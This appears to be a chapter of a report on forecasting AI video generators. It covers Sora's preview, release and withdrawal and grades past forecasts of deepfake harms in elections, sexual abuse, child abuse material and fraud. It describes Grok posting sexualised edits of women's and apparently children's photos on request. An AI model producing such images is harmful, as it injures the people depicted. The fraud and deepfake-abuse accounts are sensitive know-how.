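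The length of earlier clips gave no warning of Sora's one-minute videos. Google's best high-resolution clips lasted 5.3 seconds in October 2022 and 5 seconds in January 2024. The AI Impacts formula divides a jump by the earlier rate of growth, so it cannot measure this one, because there was no earlier growth. *Lumiere* (Bar-Tal, Chefer and colleagues, 2024) points out that 5 seconds is already longer than the average shot in most media, which may be why researchers had not pushed further. Google had also shown a system for longer but cruder videos, Phenaki, in 2022, so the break in the trend was in the length of high-quality video, not in length alone.

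Viewers' preferences showed steady progress. Girdhar and colleagues at Meta reported in *Emu Video*, first posted in November 2023, that raters preferred its clips to Imagen Video's 81 per cent of the time and to Make-A-Video's 96 per cent. A forecaster who relied on the usual automated score, the video version of the Fréchet distance, would have missed this. Lower is better on that score, yet Bar-Tal and colleagues list Emu Video at 606 and Make-A-Video at 367.

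Anyone who read the methods could also have noticed that the first network in a video system was generating more of the clip. In early systems, that network generated a few tiny frames, and further networks filled the gaps and enlarged the result. Imagen Video's first network generated 16 frames of 40 by 24 pixels, according to Google Research's *Imagen Video* page, or one pixel for every 8,192 in the finished clip. Lumiere's first network generated all 80 frames at 128 by 128 pixels, about 85 times as many pixels. Generating every frame together makes it easier to keep a walking person's legs consistent. Two systems from one company are weak evidence of a trend, but OpenAI later gave a similar explanation for Sora's consistency.

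The diffusion transformer now looks like the most important precursor. A transformer is the type of network behind most language models. In *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*, Peebles and Xie (2022) cut each compressed picture into square patches, which the network processed much as a language model processes words. They trained 12 models that varied in size and patch size. Models that used more computation per picture had lower Fréchet distances. Training also stayed stable at every size with the same settings, which matters to a company considering spending far more on a single model.

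In December 2022 this paper was one of many on image generators, and its models produced only still pictures from a fixed list of categories, so it looks like an obvious clue only in hindsight. OpenAI's hiring was a better clue. The first two names on its Sora report are Tim Brooks, who had published research in 2022 on generating long videos, and Bill Peebles. An observer who noticed that OpenAI had hired both could have guessed what they were working on.

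By the end of January 2024, a careful observer could have been fairly confident that sharper clips with more movement would arrive within a year, and would have known of a promising way to improve pictures by using more compute. But no public evidence showed that a developer had already used that extra compute on video, or that a clip could stay coherent for a minute.

### What OpenAI showed on 15 February 2024

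OpenAI presented Sora in 2024 with a page of sample clips, *Creating video from text*, and a technical report, *Video generation models as world simulators*. The best-known clip follows a woman in a leather jacket down a neon-lit Tokyo street. Sora could show the same character in several shots, and people and objects often, though not always, looked the same when they came back into view.

OpenAI also published clips that had gone wrong. A basketball went through a hoop and exploded, wolf pups appeared from nowhere, and archaeologists dug up a plastic chair that bent as if it were soft. The technical report described a man who left bite marks in a burger, while the sample page warned that a bitten cookie might show no mark. A model that succeeds on only some attempts could produce both results. Al-Sibai, in *OpenAI Reveals Impressive AI That Generates Photorealistic Video*, asked how many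 clips OpenAI had made to get the ones it showed and how much computing power they took. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered some of the doubts by posting clips that the public had requested that day, but he could still choose which requests to fulfil and which results to post.

The most useful evidence for a forecaster was OpenAI's comparison of videos generated from one prompt at three levels of training compute: a base amount, 4 times that amount and 32 times that amount. OpenAI used the same starting noise each time, so the differences came from training rather than chance. It described the improvement as marked, but it chose the prompt, gave no scores and did not disclose the base amount.

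The comparison also suggests how steady progress could have looked like a sudden jump to the public. If a developer's compute for video grew fourfold a year, a 32-fold increase would take two and a half years, and outsiders would see several intermediate models. A company that already has the chips can move them to video and make the same increase in one project. If OpenAI did this, its staff could have watched the clips improve during training, while outsiders saw only the finished model's output. It is not known how quickly OpenAI increased its own compute for video.

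Most of Sora's parts were public. Its technical report cites earlier work on diffusion transformers, on compressing pictures before generating them, and on handling images of different shapes and sizes. OpenAI had already used detailed machine-written captions for its image generator DALL·E 3. The report also cites a December 2023 paper in which Gupta and colleagues used a transformer in a video diffusion model to make clips of a few seconds. Sora's better frames and steadier motion continued a visible trend, but it was new in combining all these methods in one large model. Only OpenAI knew the model's size, data and compute, and that the combination worked for a full minute of video.

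### How surprised people were

On the day OpenAI previewed Sora, Thurrott's *OpenAI Announces Sora, a Futuristic Text-to-Video AI Model* said that readers must have expected such a model, but not so soon. Marques Brownlee, who reviews technology on YouTube, called one clip among the most convincing AI videos he had seen and compared the moment to the arrival of ChatGPT. Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal*, who made videos for a living, posted, "It was nice knowing you all." Jim Fan, a researcher at Nvidia, warned people not to mistake Sora for a creative toy like DALL·E, according to The Stack's *OpenAI's "Sora" lets you create video from text*.

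Brownlee and Stern knew what good video looks like, but they were not following the research on generators. Other developers' work is better evidence of how foreseeable Sora was. In March 2024, MIT Technology Review's *What's next for generative video* described the tech world as stunned by the speed of progress. It also profiled Haiper, a British start-up that had switched to generating video six months earlier and, like Sora, combined diffusion with a transformer. Haiper's founders had evidently seen the opportunity before OpenAI showed Sora.

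Haiper's chief executive, Yishu Miao, compared the video generators of early 2024 to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. OpenAI later compared the original Sora to GPT-1 and Sora 2 to GPT-3.5. Forecasters should not build a timetable on such comparisons, because nobody specified what was being compared.

The warning also reached few of the people who might need it. John Wissinger of Blackbird AI, which tracks misinformation, told MIT Technology Review that the vast majority of people had no idea such technology existed.

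### Ten months of notice

OpenAI said it was showing Sora early partly to give the public "a sense of what AI capabilities are on the horizon". It released Sora to the public 298 days later, on 9 December 2024. This is an unusually clear case of a laboratory giving notice of a capability, and OpenAI described in its announcements how it used the time.

| February 2024 | December 2024 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI is building a classifier to detect Sora's videos | An internal search tool helps OpenAI check whether a video came from Sora |
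| OpenAI plans to add C2PA metadata, a signed record of a file's origin | Every video carries it, with a visible watermark by default |
| OpenAI will reject prompts for a celebrity's likeness | Only a small group of testers can upload pictures of people |
| Clips last up to a minute | Clips last up to 20 seconds |
| Red teamers and selected artists have access | Paying adults have access, except in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area |

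The December details come from OpenAI's *Sora is here* (2024). Between the preview and the December release, OpenAI carried out the red teaming described in its system card, published seven short films by invited filmmakers, and developed a faster version called Sora Turbo. It explained the release much as it had the preview, saying that society needed time to develop norms and safeguards.

Nearly all of this work concerned OpenAI's own product, and the search tool, metadata and visible watermark did not apply to anyone else's generator. A newspaper with a suspicious video could not use the search tool directly, because only OpenAI could run it. Metadata is easy to strip from a file, and BGR's *OpenAI Finally Releases AI Video Generator Sora To The Public* reported that subscribers who paid 200 dollars a month could download clips without the visible watermark.

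Other video generators reached the public before Sora. In March 2024, MIT Technology Review expected the market to become crowded within months, and in June Kuaishou, Luma AI and Runway all launched generators that drew comparisons with Sora. Tencent published the weights of HunyuanVideo in December, the same month as Sora's release. A platform that started preparing on the day of Sora's preview therefore had about four months before the public could use comparable tools, although those tools made clips much shorter than a minute.

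The best clips in the February preview also overstated what Sora's users would get in December. Subscribers on the 20-dollar plan could make 5-second clips. On release day, Willison (2024), in *Sora*, asked for a pelican riding a bicycle, and halfway through the clip the pelican changed shape and rode the other way. The preview was a better guide to what the field as a whole would achieve.

OpenAI admitted in February that it could not predict all the ways people would abuse the technology, and said it had to learn from real use. It could not learn much about this from ten months with a few hundred trusted users.

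### Speech and sound in 2025

The next large advance was native sound, in which one system generates the picture together with speech and sound effects. Google's Veo 3 brought it to subscribers in May 2025, and OpenAI's Sora 2 followed on 30 September.

Generated video with sound had clear precursors. MM-Diffusion generated video and audio together in 2022. In June 2024, Google DeepMind showed a system that made soundtracks for silent clips and acknowledged that the system still had trouble matching speech to lips. Meta's *Movie Gen* added sound effects and music to its videos that October, but not speech. By the end of 2024, an observer could reasonably have expected generated video with sound within a year or two. Speech, which mattered most for impersonation, was still uncertain.

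Veo 3 continued this trend and combined capabilities that already existed in separate tools. Outsiders could not have known when Google would consider the model's lip synchronization good enough to release. Even at release, Google's testers described its speech as hard to control.

After May 2025, sound in a rival's next model was easy to predict, and Sora 2 had it four months later. There was little other notice, as WIRED revealed the app only about a day before OpenAI announced it, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts Sora 2 AI video generator app with sound and self-insertion*. The feature that put users and their friends into videos was harder to foresee, because OpenAI had tested it only in private. However, Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025) notes that Meta had made similar moves towards social AI video.

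Sora 2's better physics was easier to predict than the Sora app. OpenAI had used a basketball video to illustrate Sora's faults in February 2024, and it returned to basketball in September 2025 to show how Sora 2 had improved. When a player missed a shot, the ball now rebounded off the backboard instead of jumping into the hoop.

Developers' lists of weaknesses are a good guide to what they will work on next but a poor one to when they will succeed. Singer and colleagues named longer videos with multiple scenes as future work in September 2022, and OpenAI showed them 17 months later. Bar-Tal and colleagues called multiple shots an open challenge in January 2024, and Sora could make them the following month. The basketball error took 19 months to fix. Some weaknesses last much longer and are easy to overlook when choosing examples in hindsight. In November 2026, more than three years after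 the Will Smith clip, Chinese creators were still complaining about noodles in generated videos.

### Why OpenAI withdrew Sora

OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would discontinue Sora. The website and app closed on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 24 September as the closing date for the API, which let other companies' software use the model.

OpenAI decided to discontinue the Sora video app mainly because of computing power. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that Sora used a great deal of compute while OpenAI was trying to concentrate on business products and faced stronger competition from Anthropic and Google. OpenAI's statement to CBS News, in *OpenAI pulls the plug on its Sora AI video app*, also cited focus and growing demand for compute. The company reportedly moved Sora's processing capacity to a new model,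 code-named Spud, for coding and business products.

Sora lost roughly a million dollars a day, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, which draws on *Wall Street Journal* reporting. Daily users peaked at about a million and soon fell to less than half that, so OpenAI was losing more than two dollars a day for each remaining user. Downloads had fallen 45 per cent by January. The Sora team proposed a new video model for use inside ChatGPT, but OpenAI decided that training it would cost too much. Industry sources also told The Verge that Sora was behind its rivals (Field, 2026, *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator*). None of these accounts gives misuse as the reason for the shutdown.

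Outsiders could have foreseen the cost problem. OpenAI said at the December 2024 release that it was still trying to make the technology affordable. When it launched Sora 2, its only plan to make money from the app was to charge for extra videos when demand exceeded the available compute. But in late 2025 Disney agreed to invest a billion dollars in OpenAI and license more than 200 characters, which suggested a long commitment to video. The deal ended along with Sora, before any money had changed hands. Only people inside OpenAI could see that it was choosing between a new video model and Spud.

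The closure was poor evidence about what video generators could do. Some traders on Manifold's film market sold when they heard the news, but the best score on Arena rose 76 points between early March and mid-May 2026, when OpenAI announced and carried out the closure. Sora 2 Pro was already 19th on Artificial Analysis' text-to-video ranking at the time of the announcement. OpenAI's researchers kept working on simulating the physical world for robotics, and The Information has since reported on a plan to revive Sora.

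### Longer clips in 2026, and how much notice people had

The most recent advance came in autumn 2026, when Kling 4.0 made 30 seconds of 4K video in one pass and Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash let users edit clips by conversation. Kling's clip length was close to what a simple forecast would have given. Sora let users make 20-second clips in December 2024, and Sora 2 Pro let them make 25-second clips in autumn 2025. A straight line through those points reaches 30 seconds in late summer 2026. Two points are weak support for a trend, however. Developers also limit clip length to save computing power, so Kling's developers may have been able to make longer clips before they offered them.

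Editing by conversation combined a video generator with a language model's ability to follow instructions. People could already edit still pictures this way, so its extension to video was not very surprising. The public also knew about its most dangerous form, changing what a person says, by May 2026, when Google said it was holding that feature back. Google gave no date, but its notice was more specific than most warnings. By contrast, outsiders could not have learned from any trend or announcement that Seedance 2.0 could produce a convincing copy of a man's voice from his photograph.

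For each advance, the table lists the time between the developer's first demonstration and public release, along with the best earlier sign of the advance.

| Advance | First shown | First public use | Developer's notice | Best earlier sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sora | 15 February 2024 | 9 December 2024 | 298 days | Diffusion transformers, 14 months before the preview |
| Sound in Veo 3 | May 2025 | May 2025 | Little or none | Google DeepMind's soundtracks, 11 months before |
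| Sound in Sora 2 | 30 September 2025 | 30 September 2025, by invitation | None | Veo 3, four months before |

OpenAI announced Sora ten months before releasing it but gave no advance notice of Sora 2. Competition is a likely reason, since by 2025 a developer that showed a model and then waited could expect rivals to release theirs first. Outsiders trying to predict Sora 2's ability to generate sound had to rely on another company's product.

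How much warning a preview gives also depends on which capability someone is worried about. Short, realistic clips reached the public about four months after OpenAI showed Sora, so a platform worried about brief fakes on social media had little time to prepare. A court worried about long, unbroken recordings had years. Sora 2 Pro stopped at 25 seconds, and OpenAI closed the product without ever letting users generate the full minute shown in the preview in one go. More than two and a half years after that preview, Kling 4.0 reached 30 seconds.

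## Forecasts of harm and what followed

A forecaster who predicted Sora's release date exactly would still have had to predict how people would use it. Several forecasters were roughly right about the technology but wrong about the harm. Some of the worst damage came from crude deepfakes, although other forecasters had assumed that deepfakes had to be nearly perfect to do much damage.

### The deepfakes that did not come in 2020

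Between 2018 and 2020, American politicians, scholars and security companies repeatedly warned that deepfakes could upset the next presidential election. *Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections* (Meneses, 2021) collects many of these warnings. Senator Marco Rubio said threatening the United States had once required aircraft carriers and nuclear weapons, but now required only a very realistic fake video. Matt Price of the security company ZeroFox asked people to imagine a deepfake going viral two or three days before the vote. In one survey, 42 per cent of respondents thought it very or extremely likely that deepfakes would mislead voters in 2020.

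AI-generated videos were "little more than a cameo" in the campaign, according to VentureBeat, although the technology was available. Meneses notes that people released thousands of deepfakes in the year before the election, but most were pornographic, and hundreds of others were harmless, such as jokes and art.

Some warnings are hard to grade because they did not specify a date or a result. The legal scholars Danielle Citron and Robert Chesney wrote that well-timed fakes were "bound to tip an outcome sooner or later", which no single election could disprove. *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019) quotes the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who predicted only that someone would attempt to manipulate an election with a deepfake. Someone later did, but attempting to manipulate an election is much easier than changing its result. A forecaster should specify whether a prediction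 is about an attempt, the number of people who see the fake, or its effect on votes.

About a year before the 2020 election, the security company Nisos took a minority view, saying it did not expect widespread use of deepfakes in disinformation campaigns in the near term, including in that election. Its analysts had looked at demand as well as quality. *Analyzing the Commoditization of Deepfakes* (Volkert and Ajder, 2020) describes a search of more than 200 marketplaces, forums and channels on the deep and dark web, which found only one notable seller. Volkert worked at Nisos and Ajder at Deeptrace, a company that monitored deepfakes. They suggested that free tools were still too poor for most crime, and that criminals avoided advertising a service that would attract the police. Sellers might have been using private channels, but Volkert and Ajder thought this less likely because it would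 have limited the number of customers.

Tim Hwang, who had led Google's policy work on AI, reached a similar conclusion by comparing costs and benefits in *Deepfakes* (2020), a report for a NATO research centre. He wrote that researchers used up to eight processors for the best deepfakes, at a few thousand dollars each. The forger also needed recordings of the target, technical skill and a believable script. Crude fakes needed almost none of this. In May 2019, for example, someone slowed down a recording of Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, so that she seemed drunk. One tweet of it had more than 6.3 million views by the end of July, according to Biometric Update's *harmful application of deepfakes growing rapidly online new report warns*.

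A forger can even use real footage with a false description. CSIS's *Trust Your Eyes?* cites riots in India in June 2018, in which eight people died after a video of an apparent kidnapping spread on WhatsApp. The video came from a Pakistani child-safety campaign.

Hwang published a second report in July 2020, for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It added the problem of attribution, because a government that commissions a deepfake wants nobody to trace it. Hwang also listed training time and data availability as limits on even sophisticated actors. In August he told reporters that Russia's Internet Research Agency achieved a lot with cheap labour and simple technology, and probably had little to gain from even small AI projects, according to ETCentric's *Quality of Deepfakes and Textfakes Increase Potential Impact*.

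### Whether the warnings prevented the harm

Meneses gives four reasons why malicious political deepfakes played so small a part:

1. Social networks adopted rules against them. Facebook announced its policy in January 2020 and Twitter in February.
2. California and Texas passed laws. California's law covered deceptive recordings of candidates in the 60 days before an election.
3. Deepfakes were expensive and risky to make, while selective editing and plain lies worked well enough.
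4. Journalists and the public were more alert to disinformation than they had been in 2016.

Meneses argues that the warnings helped create these conditions. If so, the people who predicted disaster may have been right about what would have happened if nobody had listened.

This is plausible for the platforms' rules, which followed heavy pressure from Congress and the press. It is less convincing for detection, because the winning program in Facebook's detection contest missed more than a third of the deepfakes in its test collection. State laws would also have done little to deter a foreign intelligence service. The third reason would hold even without the warnings, and Hwang had based his forecast on it.

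An election without a disruptive deepfake cannot settle whether warnings of one were justified. Suppose an alarmed forecaster puts the chance of such a deepfake at 60 per cent if nobody acts and 20 per cent if platforms and lawmakers take precautions, while a sceptic puts it at 5 per cent either way. If they take precautions and no disruptive deepfake appears, the sceptic had given that result a 95 per cent chance and the alarmed forecaster 80 per cent, so it was only about 1.2 times as likely under the sceptic's forecast. Without precautions, it would have been about 2.4 times as likely. Forecasters can make such cases easier to judge by giving the probabilities with and without precautions in advance.

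Counting deepfakes would also have missed one of the clearest political crises connected with them. In late 2018, Gabon's government released a video of President Ali Bongo, who had not appeared in public for months. Many people thought he looked strange and believed the video was a deepfake. A week later, soldiers attempted a coup and mentioned the video's odd appearance. Ajder and colleagues report that forensic analysts found no sign of manipulation, and the government later said that Bongo had suffered a stroke. The video contributed to the crisis because people knew that deepfakes existed.

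### Elections after the tools became cheap

By 2024, the cost argument had largely disappeared. In January, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a phone call in which a clone of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the state's primary. The man who made the recording said it had taken less than 20 minutes and cost $1. Biden won the primary anyway, and federal regulators fined the political consultant behind the calls $6 million.

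Other forgeries came closer to what people had feared. Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election in September 2023, a fake recording circulated in which a party leader seemed to discuss rigging the vote. The party lost, but nobody has shown that the recording caused its defeat. In October 2025, days before Ireland's presidential election, a fake news bulletin showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race, much as Price had imagined, but she won with about 63 per cent of the vote.

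Attempts to deceive voters with AI had become common enough to measure, but they were a small part of political deception. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 per cent of the election, political and social misinformation that its fact-checkers rated during the major elections of 2024. The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 election deepfakes from around the world and found no intent to deceive in half of them. They argued that in most of the other cases, someone could have produced a similar deception cheaply without AI.

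These figures cover only what fact-checkers and journalists noticed, so they probably miss much of what people shared in private messages. They also do not measure effects on votes. They are still useful for testing the explanations for 2020. If expense had been the main obstacle, political deepfakes should have become a much larger problem once a voice clone cost a dollar. Their modest role suggests that political forgers lacked reasons to use AI rather than the tools to do so. The test is imperfect because governments and platforms also took more precautions before the 2024 elections than they had in 2020.

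Hwang was therefore right about the 2020 election and the appeal of crude fakes, but his longer forecast has been less accurate. He expected the main danger to come from a few custom-made deepfakes that well-funded campaigns would save for a crucial moment. He thought detectors could largely contain deepfakes made with common tools, because researchers would have many examples to learn from. But the New Hampshire call came from an ordinary commercial service, and automated detection on social networks could not have stopped it because it arrived by telephone.

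### Sexual abuse, where the early count was right

In 2019, while politicians were debating elections, Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online, up from 7,964 in December 2018. Of these, 96 per cent were pornographic. The four largest deepfake pornography websites had received more than 134 million views. All the people shown in the pornographic videos that Ajder and colleagues analysed for Deeptrace were women.

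A forecaster who extrapolated from these figures would have correctly predicted the most common harm. The foreword to the same report, however, warned that without countermeasures "the integrity of democracies around the world" was at risk. People often give more weight to a possible national harm than to one already happening to individuals.

Deeptrace's count was less useful for predicting later victims. About 99 per cent of the women in the pornographic videos were actresses or musicians. Bateman (2020), in *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media in the Financial System*, explains that early face swaps needed many video samples of the target, and celebrities had plenty. One service that Ajder and colleagues found required 250 photographs and took two days. By mid-2020, Bateman reports, a forger could make a moving deepfake from a single photograph. That change put almost anyone with a social media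 account at risk, though a test of picture quality would hardly have detected it.

Hwang expected detectors to limit the harm from common deepfake tools, but people most often used these tools to make sexual deepfakes, which do harm even when viewers know they are fake.

### Forecasts and counts of AI-generated child abuse videos

In July 2024, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation, expected advances in AI to make fully generated videos of child sexual abuse more lifelike "soon", as had already happened with still images (*AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse a ‘stark vision of the future’*, 2024). This forecast can be checked against later counts. The foundation's chief technology officer, Dan Sexton, said more tentatively that the number of videos could grow if they followed the same trend as stills (*AI advances could lead to more child sexual abuse videos, watchdog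 warns*, The Guardian).

The Internet Watch Foundation recorded 13 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025, according to its report *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026). The Japan Times reported two videos for the first half of 2024 and 1,286 for the first half of 2025. Subtracting these from the annual totals gives 11 for the second half of 2024 and 2,157 for the second half of 2025.

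| Period | AI-generated videos recorded |
|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 2 |
| July–December 2024 | 11 |
| January–June 2025 | 1,286 |
| July–December 2025 | 2,157 |

The forecast was right about the direction and, as far as "soon" can be judged, about the timing. It gave no number, and a simple extrapolation would have been far too low. Confirmed reports of AI-generated abuse imagery rose from 51 in 2023 to 245 in 2024, according to The Guardian's *AI images of child sexual abuse getting ‘significantly more realistic’, says watchdog* (2025). If videos had grown at the same rate from their 2024 total, the foundation would have recorded about 62 in 2025, but it recorded 55 times that number. Reports and videos are different units, since one report can contain many videos, but that explains only part of such a large error.

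Part of the jump may come from the count's realism threshold. The 2025 count covers videos that analysts judged realistic, and in July 2024 the foundation said that fully generated videos could not yet pass for real ones, so a modest improvement could have moved many clips into the count at once. Open-weights video models improved markedly around the end of 2024, which is consistent with the timing of the jump, but the published figures do not show which tools offenders used. The figures also do not measure how much material exists, because they depend on where analysts look, and one website can add hundreds of videos.

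The combined total of AI child sexual abuse images and videos showed almost none of the shift from stills to video. The Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026) reports that the total rose by only 14 per cent in 2025, to 8,029. That implies about 7,000 items in 2024, nearly all of them stills. Videos went from about 0.2 per cent of the total to 43 per cent, while the number of stills fell by roughly a third.

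The fall in stills did not last. The foundation assessed 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026 (*AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026 already exceed*, 2026), compared with 4,512 in all of 2025 (Pandey, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, 2026). The 2026 figure excludes video (InternetUA, *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році*, 2026), so it does not show whether the growth in videos continued.

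Britain's Report Remove service helps under-18s get sexual images of themselves taken offline. In the first half of 2026 it received 420 reports of images that the child believed were faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of these fakes may have been made with ordinary editing software, but the reports are still valuable because they come from victims, unlike the foundation's other counts, which start from files.

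### Ten scenarios for financial harm

Bateman's July 2020 report for the Carnegie Endowment is unusually easy to check because it describes ten separate crimes. For each, he set out how criminals already committed it, how deepfakes or other AI-generated material might help, and whether criminals were likely to use such material. He gave no probabilities or dates, so the table lists his judgements only as broadly right or wrong.

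| Scenario | Bateman's judgement in 2020 | What followed | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity theft | Useful in sophisticated crimes; unlikely to replace existing methods | Hong Kong police found at least 20 uses of deepfakes to fool face checks with stolen identity cards in 2023 | Right |
| Impostor scams | A help to skilled fraudsters, but less common than indiscriminate calls | Many families report cloned voices; no reliable count | Probably right |
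| Extortion | Feasible, but a major shift unlikely | Over 100 Singapore public servants received threats with faked images in 2024 | Right that it was feasible; scale unclear |
| Payment fraud | Already happening; live video a possible next step | The engineering firm Arup lost about $25 million after a fake video meeting in 2024 | Right |
| Share manipulation with faked events | Could work, especially against small companies | Many fake celebrity investment adverts; no well-documented large price movement | Not yet seen |
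| Share manipulation with bots | Possible, with detection improving too | No well-documented case | Not yet seen |
| Bank run | Simpler deceptions might serve better | No well-documented case | Right so far |
| Flash crash | Possible, but would need great skill | A fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly moved US shares in 2023 | Too high an estimate of the skill needed |
| Faked government action | More dangerous where people distrust officials | No well-documented market crisis | Not yet seen |
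| Fake public comments to regulators | A powerful new method | Concerns generated text, so outside generative media | Not graded |

The first four scenarios, which Bateman called "narrowcast", have all happened. In these, a criminal sends the forgery privately to one person or a small group. The other six are "broadcast" scenarios that depend on the public, and the only clear example among those involving images or sound lasted a few minutes. Bateman had complained that policymakers worried about public deception but paid little attention to private deception.

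Deepfakes helped fraudsters more than they helped political campaigns, although the tools were much the same. This is probably due in part to the difference between private and public forgeries. A private forgery has to convince only one person for a short time, often under pressure, and no journalist or rival sees it, whereas a public one attracts thousands of sceptical viewers and the person it shows can deny it.

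The payment fraud scenario best shows how much the danger grew. Bateman cites a 2019 case in which criminals apparently cloned the voice of a German chief executive and persuaded a British subordinate to transfer 243,000 dollars. In early 2024, an Arup employee in Hong Kong made 15 transfers after joining a video conference in which the finance director and all the other colleagues were fakes. Arup lost about a hundred times as much as the company in the 2019 case. Bateman had described swapping faces on a live call as technically possible, and had suggested that victims might overlook flaws because video calls often have poor picture quality.

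Volkert and Ajder said in February 2020 that the free tools were too poor for most criminal purposes. They were right that little crime was visible then and that it would increase as quality improved. But the first voice fraud had already succeeded in 2019, when the victim recognised what seemed to be his boss's slight German accent over the telephone, and that was enough to convince him. Fraudsters have not needed perfect deepfakes, which still do not exist by the strictest of Hao Li's standards.

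Total losses are harder to interpret. The next table compares Bateman's figures for 2019 with later ones from the same US agencies.

| Type of fraud | Reported US losses, 2019 | Reported US losses, 2024 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business email compromise, including fake payment requests | $1.7 billion | $2.8 billion | About 1.6 times |
| Impostor scams | $667 million | $2.95 billion | About 4.4 times |
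| Extortion, excluding ransomware | $107 million | $143 million | About 1.3 times |

These totals include every method criminals used, and most victims cannot tell whether a voice was a clone. Deepfakes may have contributed to the rise in impostor scams, but fake text messages, cryptocurrency and better organised gangs also contributed. A loss as large as Arup's would have been less than 1 per cent of the American total for business email compromise in 2024.

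Bateman's judgement about the economy as a whole has held up. He expected serious losses for particular people and companies, but no serious threat to the stability of major economies. A bank that read his report in 2020 could have used it to decide which staff to train first, but not to estimate its losses.

### How access turns an old capability into a new danger

In late December 2025, X, Elon Musk's social network, made it easier for users to edit pictures with Grok, the chatbot built into the site. Users began replying to women's photographs by asking Grok to put the women in bikinis or transparent clothing, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised pictures in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate does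 not show how many of the people pictured had consented.

On 9 January 2026, X began allowing only paying subscribers to edit images in replies. A few days later, it said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. That month, The Independent ran a headline about the restrictions beside its article *Criminals using AI to create ‘frightening’ number of child sexual abuse videos* (2026).

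The capability was more than six years old. In June 2019, an app called DeepNude could already remove the clothes from photographs of women, and Ajder and colleagues recorded the app's short history in detail. The table compares DeepNude with the services that copied it and with Grok.

| | DeepNude, June 2019 | Copies, summer 2019 | Grok on X, late December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Free with a large watermark; $50 without | $1 a picture or $20 a month | Free |
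| What the user did | Installed a computer program | Uploaded a photograph to a website | Replied to a post |
| Where the picture appeared | On the user's computer | On the user's computer | In public, below the original photograph |
| Known scale | 95,464 active users in June | Unknown | About 3 million sexualised images in 11 days |

Grok's better image quality was probably a small part of the difference between it and DeepNude. People who would never pay 50 dollars for a program or look for a specialised website could now get a picture by typing a short reply. Other users saw the result at once and could copy the request. The victim saw it too, which gave harassers another reason to make these pictures.

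Forecasters tend to treat the share of people who will abuse a tool as fixed, but it depends heavily on how much trouble the abuse takes. Suppose that 10 million people briefly want to make an abusive picture. If they have to install a program and only one in 10,000 is willing to, 1,000 people will go ahead. If they only have to type a reply and one in 100 is willing to, 100,000 will. The number is a hundred times larger even if people's wishes and the quality of the pictures stay the same.

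In August 2025, xAI, the company behind Grok, introduced a "spicy" setting for its image and video generator, and a journalist found that it produced nude videos of Taylor Swift without an explicit request for nudity. Outsiders could have foreseen the danger at least four months ahead from this sign of weak safeguards and X's hundreds of millions of users. Preference rankings would not have helped, because they do not record whether a generator is free, what it refuses to make, or where it publishes the result.

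After a journalist wrote about DeepNude, so many people tried to download the app that its website went down within a day. The developers said they had greatly underestimated the number of requests, and they withdrew the app. Copies kept circulating because the developers could not disable software already on other people's computers, whereas X could switch off a feature that ran on its own servers.

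### How long closed video models stay ahead

Open-weights generators create the same problem on a larger scale. For a platform or a bank, the most useful lead time is therefore the gap between the release of a strong closed model and that of an open model of similar quality. The measurements of this gap discussed in earlier chapters differ.

| Test | Open model | Closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
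| Viewers' preferences, December 2026 | MiniMax H3, July 2026 | Seedance 2.0, March 2026 | About four months, with 24 Elo points still to gain |
| Viewers' preferences, August 2026 | LTX 2.3, March 2026 | Veo 3.1, January 2026 | More than two months; the open model was 93 points behind |
| Crisis clips that fooled all five judges | 1.6% for a group of open models | Roughly 10% for Kling and Seedance 2.0 | Open models had not caught up |
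| A person speaking, made from a real frame | Viewers did no better than guessing with LTX 2.3 | Not tested | No further improvement needed to fool these viewers |

A 93-point gap means that voters would choose Veo 3.1 about 63 per cent of the time. A bank that waited for open models to close that gap would have prepared for impersonation too late, but a news organisation worried about fake footage of floods and battles had more time to prepare.

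The four-month estimate is based on one pair of models, and it can change when a company changes its policy on publishing weights. Alibaba published the weights of Wan 2.2 in July 2025 but kept those of Wan 2.6 closed in December. If several developers did the same, the lag would grow even as their technology improved, while a single company could eliminate the lag in a day by publishing its best model.

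Publishing the weights is also only the first step towards wide access. A large video model may need hardware that few people own, until other developers compress it or offer it through a cheap website. The same happened with the first face-swap programs. Ajder and colleagues found that many required programming knowledge and a powerful graphics processor, but online services already sold finished videos for as little as $2.99. Forecasters who want to know when ordinary offenders will have a capability should watch for services like these, which can appear soon after the weights do.

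## What technology assessment advises when a forecast is uncertain

Many forecasters overestimated political deepfakes in 2020, while extrapolating from the number of AI-generated child abuse videos counted in 2024 would have greatly underestimated the number in 2025. People who act on such forecasts need a way of making decisions that works even when the forecast is wrong. Technology assessment, the study of a technology's effects before they are settled, has dealt with this problem since the 1960s.

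### Decisions that are easy to correct

Collingridge advised people to make decisions that are easy to correct, because he did not expect better prediction to solve his dilemma. A decision is easy to correct if its makers can discover a mistake quickly, the mistake does little damage in the meantime, and they can undo it cheaply.

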